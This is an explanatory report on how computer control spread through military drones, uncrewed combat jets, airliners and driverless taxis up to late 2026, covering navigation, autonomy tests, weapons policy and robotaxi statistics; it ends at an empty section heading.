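In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot. This increased American interest in reconnaissance aircraft without a pilot to capture (Ehrhard 2010, *Air Force UAVs*). The most important result was the Lightning Bug, a jet drone adapted from a practice target. A transport aircraft released it in the air, and it followed a programmed route, took photographs on film and came down by parachute. The Air Force flew more than 3,500 drone missions in the Vietnam War.

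Ehrhard's account shows that navigation was much harder than holding height. In 1965 the Air Force asked for a version that could fly below the monsoon clouds. Engineers connected an air-pressure altimeter to the flight controls, and the drone went from concept to combat in just over six months. But its navigation system, which measured speed with radar, drifted by about 3 percent of the distance flown. After 200 miles the drone had an even chance of being six miles off course, and nine miles off by the end of a 100-mile photographic run. At low altitude it had to pass within a mile of a target to get useful pictures. Before the 1973 ceasefire the drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets, mostly because of navigation errors.

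In 1972 the Air Force added a receiver for timed signals from ground radio stations and a television camera that let an operator in the launch aircraft see ahead. Ehrhard credits advances in small circuits for the television link. Both additions helped, but they depended on radio signals that an enemy could jam.

The Air Force abandoned uncrewed combat aircraft after Vietnam and returned to them only in the 1990s, according to Clark's study for the Air University. Chips improved steadily throughout those years, but Ehrhard told an audience that the history of drones had been "cyclical" and "not progressive", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He thinks the lack of a cheap, reliable way to determine a drone's position held drones back even after the invention of the microprocessor, and that competition from satellites, crewed aircraft and missiles may have mattered even more.

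### Terrain matching

Cruise missiles corrected for the drift by checking their position against the ground. The United States put such missiles into service in the early 1980s, and they did need digital computers. Each missile carried maps of ground height for selected areas along its route. A radar altimeter measured the missile's height above the ground, a second altimeter used air pressure to measure its height above sea level, and the difference gave the height of the ground. The computer collected a row of these heights, compared them with the heights at every possible position on the map, and took the position with the smallest total difference as the best estimate of where the missile was.

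If the row has 50 heights and the map has 10,000 possible positions, one fix takes 500,000 subtractions. The altitude-holding loop described earlier would take about 20 minutes to do that many calculations. So computing power made a difference here, although the method also needs an existing map and works badly over flat ground or sea.

### Fly-by-wire

In most early aircraft, cables ran from the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal, usually to a computer that works out how to move the surfaces. Designers wanted this because it let them build unstable aircraft again, with smaller tails and less drag. A person can't react fast enough to balance an unstable jet, but computerised controls make what NASA calls "dozens of subtle adjustments a second". Boeing estimated that relaxing the stability of one of its tankers would cut the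 airframe's weight by a quarter.

Analog computers were fast enough for fly-by-wire control. Canada's CF-105 interceptor flew with analog fly-by-wire in 1958, and so did the original F-16, the US Air Force's first operational fly-by-wire aircraft. But engineers had to rebuild the circuits to change how the aircraft handled. With a digital computer, they could change the software instead, though by NASA's account half of all software changes introduce new faults.

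NASA tried the digital version on an F-8 fighter, which first flew with it on 25 May 1972. Tomayko, in *Computers Take Flight*, calls it the first digital fly-by-wire aircraft to operate without a mechanical backup. The computer came from the Apollo moon programme and had only about two thousand words of rewritable memory. The team removed the fighter's guns and ammunition boxes to make room for the computer and other equipment, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

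Fly-by-wire also made it easier to remove the pilot, because a program or a radio operator can send the same electrical commands as a pilot's stick. Boeing's Condor, an experimental drone of the 1980s that never entered service, flew from take-off to landing under the control of its own computers. When its rudder jammed at full deflection on one flight, the software moved the other control surfaces to compensate and the aircraft landed safely. This is the strongest example in Ehrhard's history of what better computers added to flight control.

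### Satellites, small sensors and data links

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and adds it up over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. A small constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of roughly ½ × b × t² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is 18 metres out after a minute and 1,800 metres out after ten. A faster processor would not reduce this error, because it comes from the measurements.

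The American satellite navigation system GPS, which became fully operational in 1995, let aircraft repeatedly measure their position with an error that doesn't grow with distance flown. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver uses the delays of at least four signals to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The receiver needs some digital processing, but the satellites were the decisive addition.

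Because GPS kept correcting the drift, aircraft could use much less accurate inertial sensors. Manufacturers had learned to etch tiny accelerometers and gyroscopes from silicon, and mass-produced them first for car airbags and later for phones. These sensors weigh a few grams and cost a few dollars. They made small drones affordable, including the Parrot AR.Drone, a four-rotor toy that went on sale in 2010. The chip industry's manufacturing methods therefore helped small drones by improving sensors, separately from any gains in processors.

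Data links let drones send back pictures during flight. In the 1960s a radio link couldn't carry detailed images from a distant, low-flying drone, so people had to recover the film, fly it to a laboratory and develop it, and getting useful intelligence took days. The radio bands that can carry video reach little further than the horizon, which is about 35 kilometres away for an aircraft at 100 metres. A satellite link removes that limit. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board later concluded that fairly cheap drones of limited ability had done complex jobs over Afghanistan and Iraq because they could draw on a wider network.

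### Moving the pilot to the ground

The Predator combined GPS with a satellite link, and the US military first used it over the Balkans in the mid-1990s. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, its crews passed targets to an air operations centre as they saw them. Whittle (2022) traces the project to arm the Predator from spring 1999 to the armed aircraft's use over Afghanistan in October 2001. A pilot and a sensor operator flew it from a ground station, which could be in Nevada while the aircraft was over Afghanistan.

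A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a communications satellite and down again. Video from the Predator and commands to it each had to make that trip, and with processing the total delay exceeded a second. That was too long for landing by hand, so a second crew near the runway handled take-offs and landings over a direct radio link. In this respect the Predator was less automatic than the C-54 of 1947. The Global Hawk took off and landed by itself, and in April 2001 one flew non-stop from California to Australia on a planned route.

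In 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the military had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001. That is one doubling every 18 months, which is coincidentally the pace people often give for Moore's law.

### Why steering came before recognition

Height, tilt and heading are each a single number that an instrument can read, so a machine can find the error by subtracting the reading from the intended value. A photograph contains millions of brightness readings, and no single one is enough to distinguish an ambulance from a missile launcher. Until about 2010, people therefore did most of the work of interpreting images from military drones. The Lightning Bug photographed whatever lay under its route, and analysts studied the pictures later. The Predator's crew watched live video, and people decided whether to fire.

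The D-21, a secret reconnaissance drone that flew at more than three times the speed of sound, is an extreme example of an aircraft that could steer itself but not exercise judgement. It navigated by the stars and inertial sensors, with no pilot on the ground. On its first mission over China, in November 1969, the guidance failed, and the drone flew on until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia.

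## What do military drones and uncrewed jets now do by themselves?

By late 2026, software could make a military jet take off, follow a route, hold formation and manoeuvre against another aircraft without a human steering. On small drones, it could also follow a target that an operator had chosen. People still decided the aircraft's mission and, in nearly every case with good public evidence, whether it attacked. The evidence is weakest for the most advanced functions, because most of the evidence for them comes from manufacturers and armed forces.

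### Take-off, landing and route-following

Automatic landing is an old technology that has become much more precise. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet with no cockpit, landed on an aircraft carrier, where the runway is short and moves with the sea. On a later approach, the aircraft detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on land.

The main American programme today is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a class of uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and missiles for them. The two types are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril, a newer defence company. Prototypes have a Y before their names. The U.S. Air Force announced on 27 August 2025 that the YFQ-42A had begun flight tests. The YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October 2025, 556 days after development began, according to The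 Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026).

Anduril says its aircraft flew semi-autonomously that day, with no remote pilot. Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot drone teaming with F-22 test* adds that the take-off and landing were fully autonomous. A take-off and landing on a planned flight are automatic by the definitions used so far, even if the aircraft is new. The Global Hawk did both about 25 years earlier.

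These basic functions can still fail. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. The Air Force and the manufacturer, General Atomics, reviewed the crash jointly, and the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May, after a pause that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* puts at six weeks.

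An autopilot needs those two numbers because they determine how an aircraft responds to its controls. A heavier aircraft needs more lift to climb. If the centre of gravity is further back than the value in the software, the same elevator movement pitches the nose more sharply, and a normal correction can be too large. General Atomics hasn't published enough to show which error occurred. Its president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. So the failure was in the kind of control loop that engineers have built since 1914, and the published explanation doesn't involve the software that makes tactical choices.

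### Flying in formation

Formation flying uses another control loop, which adjusts an aircraft's speed and heading to keep a set distance from its neighbours. In *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments* (2018), Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues used simple rules of this kind to fly 30 small drones outdoors as a flock, with no central computer. Each drone moved away from neighbours that were too close, matched its speed to others nearby and turned back at the edges of the area. The drones got their positions from satellites and shared them by radio, so jamming could have disrupted the flock.

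In *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild* (2022), Xin Zhou and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. The drones used onboard cameras and computers to avoid the stems and one another, but they still exchanged their planned paths by radio.

Military demonstrations have involved more aircraft but produced less public data. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions together and flew in formation, but it published only video, with no measurements comparable to those in the two research papers. In all three cases, people chose the task and the drones worked out their own spacing and paths.

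### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

Combat manoeuvring is harder because the opponent is trying to make each planned move fail. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams' AI programs flying simulated F-16s. They fought at close range with guns only, and a program scored by keeping its aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent within gun range. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. It won all five rounds without being hit.

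Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The company said the program had gone through about four billion simulations. Lockheed Martin, which came second, published its method in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Adrian Pope and colleagues, 2021). The method used separately trained programs for different fighting styles, such as taking risky shots or staying safe, and another program that switched between them during the fight.

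The 5–0 score makes the software look more capable than it would have been in a real aircraft. The simulator gave each program the exact position and speed of its opponent, which a real fighter has to estimate from imperfect sensors. Heron's program also tended to attack head-on at very short range, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision, but in the simulator the only penalty for a collision was losing the round.

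DARPA next put such programs in the X-62A, the converted two-seat F-16 described earlier. AI software first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 test flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DARPA. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The engagements began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles an hour.

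Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off. DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights, and that the software followed the safety rules human pilots follow in training. These flights provided much better evidence than the simulator because they involved a real aircraft, real air and real delays. But DARPA didn't publish who won, so the flights show that AI could dogfight safely under test conditions, not that it was better than the pilot.

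Drone racing is the best source of published scores for autonomous drones against humans. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced a small drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer, and won 15 of 25 races. However, it had trained for that particular track, and the human pilots coped better with changes in lighting and could sometimes continue after a crash.

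Saab and the German company Helsing said that an AI program flew a Gripen E fighter through simulated long-range combat in May and June 2025, and that its opponent in the last flight was another real Gripen. A pilot was on board, and the program advised him when to fire.

### Carrying out a fighter pilot's orders

The CCA programme needs software that can follow an instruction such as "patrol this area" while a pilot in another aircraft is busy with something else. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, over a Nevada test range. Defense One (2025) reported it as a first for the Air Force's robot wingman effort, though General Atomics paid for the demonstrations from its own research budget. In a later flight, the pilot changed the MQ-20's route, sent it on patrol patterns and had it carry out simulated attacks, according to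 The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot did the same with one of the new aircraft, a YFQ-44A. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot gave broad tactical instructions, which the jet's onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks during the flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) repeats the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback".

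If that account is accurate, this is a real change from the Predator and comes close to autonomy. How close depends on how much the software had to decide for itself. An instruction to patrol could start a stored pattern, which would be automatic, or it could require the aircraft to respond to something nobody had planned for. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, tasks or software. It also gave no success rate.

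The Air Force buys this tactical software, which it calls "mission autonomy", separately from the aircraft. In June 2026 it gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for the jets and put six companies in a six-year pool to supply the software. Three of the six (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In 2021 Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the simulated dogfights. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

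For this to work, one company's software must run on another company's aircraft. The government therefore owns a common set of interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, and requires every supplier to follow it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that RTX Collins and Shield AI are already using it in semi-autonomous flights. The main software contest runs until 2027, so the Air Force ordered production aircraft about a year before it expects to know whose software most of them will use.

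### How many aircraft, and by when

The planned numbers rose sharply during 2026.

| When stated | Planned number of CCAs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2026 | 100 by 2029 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| June 2026 | more than 150 by the end of the decade, about 1,000 eventually | U.S. Air Force |
| September 2026 | at least 500 by 2032 | Military Times |
| October 2026 | 500 by 2032, 1,000 in all | ExecutiveGov |

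Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* reported that the first figure was already under review in March. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced the goal of 500 in a speech on 14 September, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The June and September goals don't contradict each other, because they have different deadlines. But if the Air Force reached 150 at the end of the decade, it would have to add 350 in the following two or three years to meet the September goal.

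The total of 1,000 did not change between June and October, and it still has no date. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* gives a different total of 1,000, made up of 500 CCAs and 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft meant to replace the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

All of these are intentions. The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027. This was its first request for money to buy them as well as develop them, and Congress had not approved it as of September. When the Air Force awarded the June contracts, it declined to tell Military Times what they were worth or how many of each aircraft they covered. So the rise from 150 to 500 is evidence of what the Air Force wants, much like the growth in Predator numbers that McGinnis cited.

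### Finding and following a target

A machine needs two abilities to attack a target it can see. Recognition means identifying what part of an image shows, such as a vehicle. Tracking means following that part from one frame to the next as the camera moves. Tracking is easier because a person can do the recognition first. Once an operator has marked the target, the software works to reduce the target's distance from the centre of the picture, much as an autopilot reduces the difference between an aircraft's actual and intended height.

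This division of work matters most in Ukraine, where both sides have used small, cheap attack drones in enormous numbers. A pilot wearing video goggles usually flies them by radio. Jamming drowns out the control signal or the video. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, so pilots often lose the picture just before the drone arrives. Onboard guidance lets the drone continue towards a target that the pilot has already chosen. Connecting the drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre solves the same problem without extra autonomy, because radio jamming can't affect the fibre.

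The most widely quoted figures for the benefit come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that a crew then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

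The second claim mostly restates the first, because if each drone has a chance p of hitting, a crew needs an average of 1/p drones for one hit. That gives 5 to 10 drones at the lower hit rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones. Bondar drew heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and developers. Her institute is independent of the manufacturers, but many of the people who supplied the numbers had a stake in the technology.

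Other estimates of the hit rate for ordinary drones are higher than hers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's drones of this type reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 percent of his team's flights were hits. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

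Jajcay's two figures describe the same crews and drones but differ by up to a factor of two because he counted different things for each. The apparent improvement from onboard guidance depends just as much on the choice of baseline. Raising the hit rate from 10 to 80 percent would be an eightfold improvement, while raising it from 40 to 70 percent would be less than twofold.

No published study has compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the guidance. Units may give the better equipment to their best pilots, or use it where the target is easiest to see. Jamming also varies along the front and changes within weeks. Onboard guidance very probably helps when a pilot loses the signal near the target, since an ordinary drone would then usually miss, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the 70–80 percent figure suggests.

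Few drones carried such guidance in the period with usable numbers. Bondar estimated that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced, or roughly 0.5 percent. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company Auterion would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine was then planning to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped about 0.7 percent of them. Other suppliers were also selling guidance, so 0.7 percent is a minimum if the kits arrived. Neither percentage is a reliable guide to late 2026, because a cheap add-on can spread quickly.

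### Choosing to use force

The CCA missile tests show how the Air Force divides an attack between a person and software. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off, its software received information about the target's position and movement, an operator told it to engage, and the aircraft fired.

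The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release one. It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person makes the decision and the software performs the steps that follow. Neither specifies how much time the operator has, or how much the operator can check when the target is far beyond sight.

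The target in that test existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson told Military Times that the missile was inert, with no live warhead (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, Air Force Times, 2026). In November a YFQ-42A fired the same kind of missile from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Both shots tested whether the aircraft could release a missile on command, not whether it could find and identify a real enemy. Other countries had fired at real target drones. Trevithick reports that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired at one, and that a missile from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit one in an Australian test.

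For decades, some weapons have attacked without a human choosing the individual target. People decide where and when to launch Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, but it then circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters that match a stored list. It can do this because radars emit a signal that is simple to measure.

Claims about newer weapons that recognise targets by sight are harder to confirm. A UN panel of experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that one had chosen and killed someone in that mode. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, but Ukraine is a party to the war. Having a suitable computer on board also doesn't show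 how often the drone chose correctly or whether crews used the function.

The Air Force's rule that a human must decide every CCA weapon release is its own choice for this programme, and it could change the rule without breaking the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version of the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that only follows a target its operator has marked counts as semi-autonomous. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

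Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The draft text under negotiation in 2025 would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over others. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the members to finish the work. The United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva group was due to report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026.

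## How far has computer control spread in civilian life?

Computers run refineries and some metro lines without moment-to-moment human control, and they can land airliners. But airliners still carry two pilots, and driverless taxis serve only parts of certain cities. Engineers have usually automated a machine earlier when they could keep unexpected things out of its surroundings.

| System | Surroundings | First use | What people still do |
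| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refinery control | a fixed plant full of instruments | 1959 | set targets and watch from a control room |
| Automatic landing | a runway with radio guidance, cleared of traffic | 1965 | two pilots monitor and can take over |
| Driverless metro | a track with no other traffic | 1981 | supervise from a control room |
| Driverless taxi | public streets | 2020 | answer the car's questions remotely |

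In 1959 Texaco let a digital computer adjust part of its refinery at Port Arthur, Texas. A refinery's pipes stay in place, and instruments measure every important temperature and pressure. Metro trains move, but only along their own track. Trains on London's Victoria line began running automatically in 1968, with a person in the cab to close the doors and watch the platform, the part of the line open to the public. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983.

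### How an airliner lands itself

Two radio transmitters beside the runway guide the aircraft, one for left and right and the other for up and down. Each sends out two overlapping beams that carry different tones. On the correct path the aircraft receives both tones equally, and if it drifts off the path, one tone becomes stronger. The autopilot steers to reduce the difference. At about 50 feet it switches to a radar altimeter and raises the nose to soften the touchdown.

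The C-54 of 1947 had already landed along a radio beam, but making automatic landing safe enough for passengers took nearly two more decades. British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, and no single autopilot was that reliable. The Trident airliner therefore had three parallel control channels. If one channel's output differed from that of the other two, the system disconnected it and the remaining two finished the landing.

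Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. Three different pairs could fail, so the chance of losing at least two channels is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million,

which is comfortably better than 1 in 10 million. But the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If all three computers run the same faulty program, they can agree on a wrong answer. Some manufacturers reduce this risk by having separate teams write different programs for different processors.

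In June 1965, a Trident landing at London's Heathrow airport made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. Sixty years later, pilots still make most landings by hand and use the automatic system mainly in fog. Airbus has tested a method that uses cameras to recognise the runway and depends less on ground equipment. One of its A350s, pictured in the British magazine FLYER, taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands just above the controls.

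### Why airliners still carry two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned research on the idea, and *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares its safety with that of today's two-pilot flights.

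The autopilot can manage a normal cruise. The difficulties arise when the machine or the remaining pilot has a problem:

- Pilots usually notice when a colleague falls ill. One simulation put the average time at 90 seconds. Eye trackers and heart monitors can't yet match that.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and pilots are bad at judging when they have recovered.
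- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In one simulator test, a pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.
- Manufacturers expect each solo period to last 120 to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, letting one pilot sleep while the other flies would be as safe as having two pilots awake. This does not show that the arrangement is dangerous. One of the simulator experiments had few participants, and Rutten and colleagues did not have full details of the systems that manufacturers planned to add. EASA now wants new monitoring technology to be shown to work on ordinary two-pilot flights first, so even letting one pilot sleep is some years away.

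In FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless*, the aviation writer Peter Garrison argues that AI could eventually fly better than a two-pilot crew. He concedes that crews sometimes save aircraft that seem lost. In 1989, after an engine failure destroyed the flight controls of a DC-10, a pilot travelling as a passenger helped steer it to Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. But Garrison thinks that crews doom several flights for each one they rescue, and that software could practise rare emergencies thousands of times in simulation.

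His count leaves out the many small problems that pilots fix before anyone needs to investigate. In one of his own examples, Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the two kinds of failure combined. The pilots stalled the aircraft, but they were flying by hand because ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. A pilotless airliner would have to handle the faults that now make an autopilot hand over to a human, including faults its designers never thought to simulate.

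### Emergency landings and uncrewed civil aircraft

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, so automation can provide a backup where there was none instead of replacing a second trained person. Garmin, an American electronics company, sells a system called Autoland that chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands the plane if the pilot can't. Thurber (2025) reports that it was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. The aircraft dated from 1984, and according to King Air Magazine its owners had added Autoland only in February 2025.

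The King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated by itself. The two pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but FLYING Magazine reports that they let it continue because conditions were complicated. The plane landed safely, which is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests. However, the pilots were ready to correct it, and Autoland is designed for emergencies in which no pilot is able to fly.

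Small delivery drones are the furthest along of the civil aircraft that fly with nobody on board. Zipline, which began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, passed one million deliveries in April 2024. Larger cargo aircraft are at an earlier stage. In late 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo plane, with nobody aboard and a pilot supervising from the ground. China is ahead in carrying passengers without a pilot. Its regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot, in 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two companies to sell rides. These were initially short sightseeing trips on planned routes, so the aircraft follows preset instructions more than it makes its own decisions.

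### How a driverless car decides what to do

A city street is much less predictable than an air route, so a driverless car needs a longer control loop. The software works through three stages several times a second.

The first is sensing. Cameras show colours and shapes, radar measures speed, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The software combines the readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and locates the car on a detailed map. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* cites a review which found that even a comprehensive set of sensors can be inadequate if the algorithms are poor or the processors too slow.

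Next, the software predicts where each object may go. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, for example, the software might estimate a 90 percent chance that she will stop behind the van and a 10 percent chance that she will swing out in front of the car.

Then the car plans a path. Suppose slowing down has a penalty of 1 and hitting the cyclist a penalty of 1,000. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is 10 percent, carrying on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the car should slow down. It should slow down even if the chance is only 1 percent, because the expected penalty is still 10. Real planners compare many more paths, but a wrong prediction can still lead a well-designed planner to make a bad choice.

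Driver assistance can use the same three stages, but the human driver has to notice mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, while the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers class this as level 2 automation. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is level 4, which means it must reach a safe state without a human driver, though only in the areas and conditions its operator has approved.

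### Help from a distance

Level 4 cars still have human help. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its remote staff answer queries sent by a car and can suggest a path, while the software on board keeps driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of stops grew as fast as the miles driven.

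The risk of depending on a connection became clear in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Police suspected a system fault. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost link to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

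Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, one fault affected all the cars at once, the same kind of failure that defeats redundant computers. Stopping is usually safe for a single car, but a hundred cars stopping on main roads create a new danger. China is preparing a mandatory standard that would require a car to cope by itself when its connection or remote help fails.

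### Rides, miles and cities in late 2026

Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than in September 2025. Rides for the whole quarter fell 3 percent from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million. Hubbard links the drop to a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months. In February, Waymo had reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week nationwide.

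Growth of 50 percent a year means doubling about every 21 months, a much slower pace than that of the world's stock of AI compute. Waymo's ridership had been growing faster. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a rise from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The article extended that trend to a million by early 2026, which was far too high.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, but mileage can overstate how much customers use the service. In California, the cars covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, up 18 percent from the second, but 47.9 percent of those miles had no passenger. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas.

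Waymo's robotaxis served 14 cities in early September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Other counts that month differed by one, partly because it is hard to say where one city ends. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five places within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

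Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, is the largest operator in China. Baidu (2026) says the service had reached 30 cities by October, including some, such as London and Hong Kong, where it was only testing. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter. Baidu announced 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the same quarter a year earlier, but the robotaxi section of its latest results gives no ride total. FintecDaily reports that by mid-2026 the cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel.

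Part of the reason may be the stoppage in Wuhan, Apollo Go's largest fully driverless area. After this fault at one operator, China froze new permits for all robotaxi companies, which held up the national industry's expansion for about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations were back in force. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

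### Do driverless cars crash less?

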